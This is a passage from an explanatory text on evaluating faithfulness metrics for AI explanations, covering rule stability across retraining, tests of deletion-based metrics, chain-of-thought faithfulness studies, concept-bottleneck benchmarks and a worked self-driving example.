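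Suppose everyone from one district in a bank's records has a low income and nobody else does. The rules "refuse people from the district" and "refuse people with a low income" are then equally accurate. If five of ten networks learn the first rule and five learn the second, 20 of the 45 pairs of networks have the same rule, so the average Jaccard similarity is 20/45 ≈ 0.44. An extractor that correctly identified every network's rule would get this score, while one that printed "low income" for all ten would score 1 despite being wrong about five of them.

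Rules can thus be perfectly faithful even if they have low similarity across seeds. How much the low similarity matters depends on what the rules are for. An auditor examining the bank's deployed network needs that network's rule, regardless of what the other nine learned. But an economist studying why people fail to repay loans should not rely on a rule that half the networks don't use.

### Finding the cause of instability

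Differences between repeated runs are the easiest to diagnose because the model and the input stay the same, so any difference must come from the explainer. Drawing more random samples in each run usually reduces these differences. Fixing the explainer's random seed hides them without making the explanation more accurate, because every run then repeats the same error.

When neighbouring inputs get different explanations, we need to check whether the model's behaviour also changed. Suppose an explanation gives the red light a score of 0.8 in one video frame and 0.1 in the next. If switching off the red-light concept lowers the probability of "stop" by the same amount in both frames, the explainer is at fault. If the effect did shrink, the explanation reflects a change in the model's behaviour. If the frames look alike and no rule accounts for that change, it is evidence against the model,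 and smoothing the explanation would hide it.

After retraining, one can first extract rules several times from a single network. If the results differ, the extractor is contributing to the instability. If they agree, one can then compare the networks' answers on new inputs, including unusual ones such as a well-paid applicant from the bad district. Networks that give different answers have learned different things, and a faithful extractor should produce different rules for them. If these networks are also equally accurate on ordinary data, the cause is probably that the data do not determine which rule is right, in which case more varied training examples might help but a better extractor will not.

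If the networks agree everywhere but their rules differ, coverage similarity distinguishes between the two remaining possible reasons. A score of 1 over all combinations of concepts means that the rule sets express the same function in different ways, while a lower score means that at least one rule set misdescribes its network.

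## Testing the metrics themselves

A faithfulness metric can itself be wrong. Researchers can test one on explanations whose faithfulness they already know, but this requires knowing how the model produces its outputs. To meet that requirement, they have used models that are easy to inspect, edited models to change how they produce outputs, and generated data from a known rule. Where none of these is possible, they can still check whether a metric gives consistent results.

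### Decision trees as the model to explain

The tests a decision tree applies to an input show how it reached its answer. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained two trees on pictures of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number that depends on how many of each a picture contains. For each of 2,000 test pictures, they listed the pixels the tree had tested and scored each one by how well its test had separated the training data. They treated these scores as a perfectly faithful explanation, which a good metric should give a perfect score.

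All four metrics tested rely on deletion. One is infidelity, described earlier. Region Perturbation deletes parts of the picture in order of importance and averages the drop in the model's output. Faithfulness Estimate deletes one part at a time and correlates the drops with the importance scores. Faithfulness Correlation does the same but accumulates the deletions.

| Metric | Expected score | Shapes on black | Shapes on textured backgrounds |
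|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Three of the four scores were much worse on textured backgrounds, where blacking out a shape leaves a picture unlike the training data, than on black backgrounds, where the result still looks familiar. Infidelity also varied between pictures, from 0 to 481 even on black backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that none of the four metrics was reliable enough for real use.

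Some of the shortfall may come from the expected scores. Region Perturbation averages drops in output, so its highest possible value depends on how far the output can fall. If the output starts at 0.5 and can't go below 0, no explanation can score more than 0.5.

The list of tested pixels is also only one reasonable account of a tree's decision. Suppose a tree decides whether the car stops. It tests for a red light and then, only if there is none, for a pedestrian. When both are present, the path contains only the red light. If an evaluator deletes the red light, the tree detects the pedestrian and the car still stops. The path records which tests ran, but deletion measures their effect on the decision, so comprehensiveness is 0 for an explanation that lists exactly what the tree computed.

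Another way to test a metric is to add errors to a correct explanation and check that the score keeps falling, which doesn't require defining a perfect score. Moustafa does this in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, adding missing features, extra features and wrong rankings in steps from 0% to 100%. Moustafa reports that a new metric passed, but gives no figures.

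A score can fall at every step and still be too high. One part of Moustafa's metric is 1 minus the fraction of all irrelevant features that the explanation includes. If 4 of the 48 features in the test data matter and an explanation names those 4 plus 4 irrelevant ones, half of it is wrong, but this part of the score is 1 − 4/44 ≈ 0.91. The reference explanations also describe the rule that generated the labels, and a model trained on those labels may have learned something else. A faithful explanation of that model would then score lower.

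### Checking for consistency

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where a test is of little use if the result depends on who marks it. They asked whether a metric ranks explanation methods the same way on different images, and whether metrics meant to measure the same thing correlate. A metric that fails these checks can't be trusted, but passing doesn't prove that a metric is right, since it can be consistently wrong.

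They used one image classifier, four explanation methods and an edge detector. The edge detector marks outlines in a picture without using the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's output. They scored all five with Faithfulness Estimate and with a version of Region Perturbation that deletes single pixels, which they ran in two orders. Deleting the most important pixels first should make the classifier's output fall quickly, and deleting the least important first should make it fall slowly.

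To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, so the rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Leaving out the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods, cut the highest value to 0.37. The values for the Faithfulness Estimate metric never exceeded 0.18.

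Changing the order of deletion also reversed the ranking. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient ranked best if the most important pixels were deleted first, and worst if the least important were deleted first. The edge detector was among the best in the second case. It marks flat patches of colour as unimportant, and painting over them removes little information from the picture, whatever the classifier relies on.

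Low agreement between images doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, because one method may explain images of frogs better and another images of ships. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an example of what can go wrong with metrics, not as a general verdict. A high score for the edge detector is stronger evidence against a metric, because we know the score is undeserved.

### Changing a model's reasons

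Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of explanations for language models in which one is faithful and the other isn't. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, mostly by putting the facts in the prompt. One copy might be told that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A metric's score is

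diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Four of the seven metrics alter the model's written reasoning and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error. Under these three metrics, an explanation is faithful if altering it changes the answer. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer. Another metric, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The table shows results for two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on checking facts and counting objects.

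| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Filler Tokens looked like a good metric on Qwen's facts, but on Gemma it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting reasoning short can leave broken sentences unlike the model's usual input, which is also the main objection to deleting parts of images. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, beating chance significantly in five of eight tests, but never by much. No metric did significantly better than chance on questions that need several steps of reasoning, but there were only 200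 of these, so even a score of 0.56 wasn't significant.

The two remaining metrics, Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, scored close to 0 everywhere, but these scores make them look worse than they are. Their results are coarse, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. A metric that gave every explanation the same result would score 0, not 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava tested a yes-or-no version of Early Answering, which scored 0.03 on Qwen's facts, compared with 0.75 for the version in the table.

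The design depends on the edits changing how the model reasons. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other in each pair. It nearly always did for facts, but it did so for fewer than half of the pairs in a fourth task, about analogies between cities and countries. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on that task with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, but we can learn little about the metric from either score if the edits didn't change how the models reasoned.

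### Data with known concepts

A test for hybrid models also needs known concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built their robot pictures for this purpose. A program draws each robot from nine body parts, and a rule known to the researchers turns the parts into a type. They can then change one thing at a time, such as which concepts the model learns, who labels them and who corrects them. The benchmark tests models rather than metrics. But because the researchers know the true rule and concepts, it can also reveal what a metric misses, as it did with the near-zero leakage score described earlier. (rsbench does a similar job for reasoning shortcuts.)

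One example is intervention gain, the rise in accuracy after someone corrects the concepts. The table shows the gain when every concept gets its true value. The first two rows are for a standard concept bottleneck model, and the third is for LF-CBM, which trains without human concept labels.

| Concepts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | +7.5 points |
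| Those that annotators would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 85.7% | +8.1 points |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | −18.3 points |

The second list has no concept for the feet of 40% of the test robots, yet its gain is slightly higher than the complete list's. Intervention gain therefore didn't reveal the missing concepts, although it did show that something was wrong with the third model.

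The gain from corrections also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the full gain and the language model's only 11%, because the language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees. That concept needed correcting most often, since the tested model's own detector did no better than chance on it. When the researchers forced the tested model to ignore knees, its accuracy before corrections went up, but the gain fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2. So a large gain can simply mean that a model relies on something it can't detect.

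Skirzyński and colleagues' other task is to check whether a Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If the model gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of boards have at least one wrong concept. At 3% it is 56%, so an average concept accuracy of 97% can look fine even though most explanations contain an error. They saw much the same thing when they lowered the resolution of the pictures. Each detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with a wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

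### When metrics disagree

If two metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three language models, two sets of questions and the four metrics that alter written reasoning. Training on one of these metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the first set and 51 of 72 on the second, more often than chance but not consistently.

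The sharpest conflict was between Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistakes worsened Paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model scores well on Adding Mistakes if its answer changes when the reasoning changes, and well on Paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded. A model that reacts more strongly to any change will therefore do better on Adding Mistakes and worse on Paraphrasing. Both metrics could still be valid, since faithful reasoning should affect the answer through its meaning, not its wording. Sun and colleagues claim to show only how far their metrics move together, not that any of them is valid.

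Metrics for hybrid models differ even more because they test different premises. The car that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" scores 100% on fidelity and 0 on concept F1, and both scores are correct.

Disagreement between two scores is more worrying when they are supposed to test the same premise. Tomsett and colleagues found that replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which explanation method ranked first. The replacement colour isn't part of the question of which pixels mattered, yet it affected the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

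### From small models to large ones

A metric that works on a decision tree or a drawing of a robot might fail on a large neural network. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem early on when they tried to create pictures with known explanations. They could do so only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to more complex ones. Zaman and Srivastava tested four of their metrics on versions of Qwen with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. The paraphrasing metric got better with size on facts and counting but worse on analogies.

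One reply is that failing an easy test is still evidence against a metric, though passing one is much weaker evidence in its favor. Damaged inputs make the metrics unreliable even for a small tree on simple pictures, and there is no obvious reason a larger network would avoid this problem.

Skirzyński and colleagues argue that a finding from an artificial task should carry over to a real task that works in the same way. They expect their Sudoku results to hold for checking that official documents contain every required section. They also have some direct evidence, since accuracy also fell on two real datasets after corrections to machine-made concepts.

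The safest course is to test the metric on the model in question, as Tomsett and colleagues advise. This is easier with hybrid models than with most others, because the developer of a model with written rules knows exactly what the reasoner computes. The developer can delete a condition from the displayed rule, or add a false one, and check whether the explanation's score drops. This test works only for the step from concepts to answer, because nobody has a reference explanation for how the network derives concepts from pixels.

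### What papers report

The review by Stan and colleagues also found few studies with human subjects. Its abstract doesn't give the number of reviewed papers that measured faithfulness, but it does describe how their emphasis tends to differ. Papers that extract rules from ordinary networks emphasise surrogates and checks of faithfulness, while papers on hybrids report that their models need less data and that their reasoning is traceable. A faithfulness metric should test such a readable trace, so reporting that a model has one doesn't replace the test.

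The data are also narrow. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020 used CUB, the bird photographs whose labels make leakage hard to measure. The next most common dataset, also of animals, appeared in 22. In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues criticized earlier papers for reporting only a metric's average over all images, although the scores varied widely from one image to the next.

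Stan and colleagues recommend that companies using such systems store fidelity and coverage scores with the model version and a record of the data. An auditor could then at least tell which model a score belongs to.

### Reading several scores together

Suppose a car that decides when to stop makes the right decision on all 1,000 test images. It has a hand-written rule to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. It also has a side channel that tracks brake lights, but the display doesn't show this channel.

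| Scene | Images | Displayed concepts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 300 | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian, no red light | 100 | Red light | Stop |
| Lorry braking ahead | 50 | None | Stop |
| Clear road | 550 | None | Go |

The developer publishes these scores:

| Metric | Score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the displayed rule | 0.95 | Whether the rule and displayed concepts give the car's answers |
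| Comprehensiveness of "red light", where displayed | 1.00 | Whether the car uses this concept |
| Similarity of the rules after retraining | 1.00 | Whether the rule stays the same |
| Average concept accuracy | 0.90 | Whether the concepts match their names |
| F1 for "pedestrian" | 0 | Whether the car can recognise pedestrians |

The strong average of the first four scores, 0.96, is meaningless because a high score on one premise can't make up for a failure on another. The similarity score shouldn't count, since retraining the network can't change a rule that people wrote.

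Looking at the images behind each imperfect score is more useful. The 50 images with a lorry account for the missing 5% of fidelity. If the developer holds the side channel at its average value and the car then goes, the cause is a bypass. The F1 of 0 comes from the 100 images with a pedestrian, all of which the car labels as red lights. Comprehensiveness doesn't measure whether a variable has the right name, so it is still perfect on those images, where switching off the variable called "red light" makes the car go.

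The display gives the right reason for only 300 of the 450 stops. For the 550 images where the car goes, it doesn't show that nothing ahead was braking.

Readers couldn't work this out from the published averages alone. With a fidelity of 95% and an average concept accuracy of 90% over two concepts, between 75% and 90% of the images could have neither kind of error, depending on how much the errors overlap. The developer could let readers work out the exact figure by publishing the results for each image.
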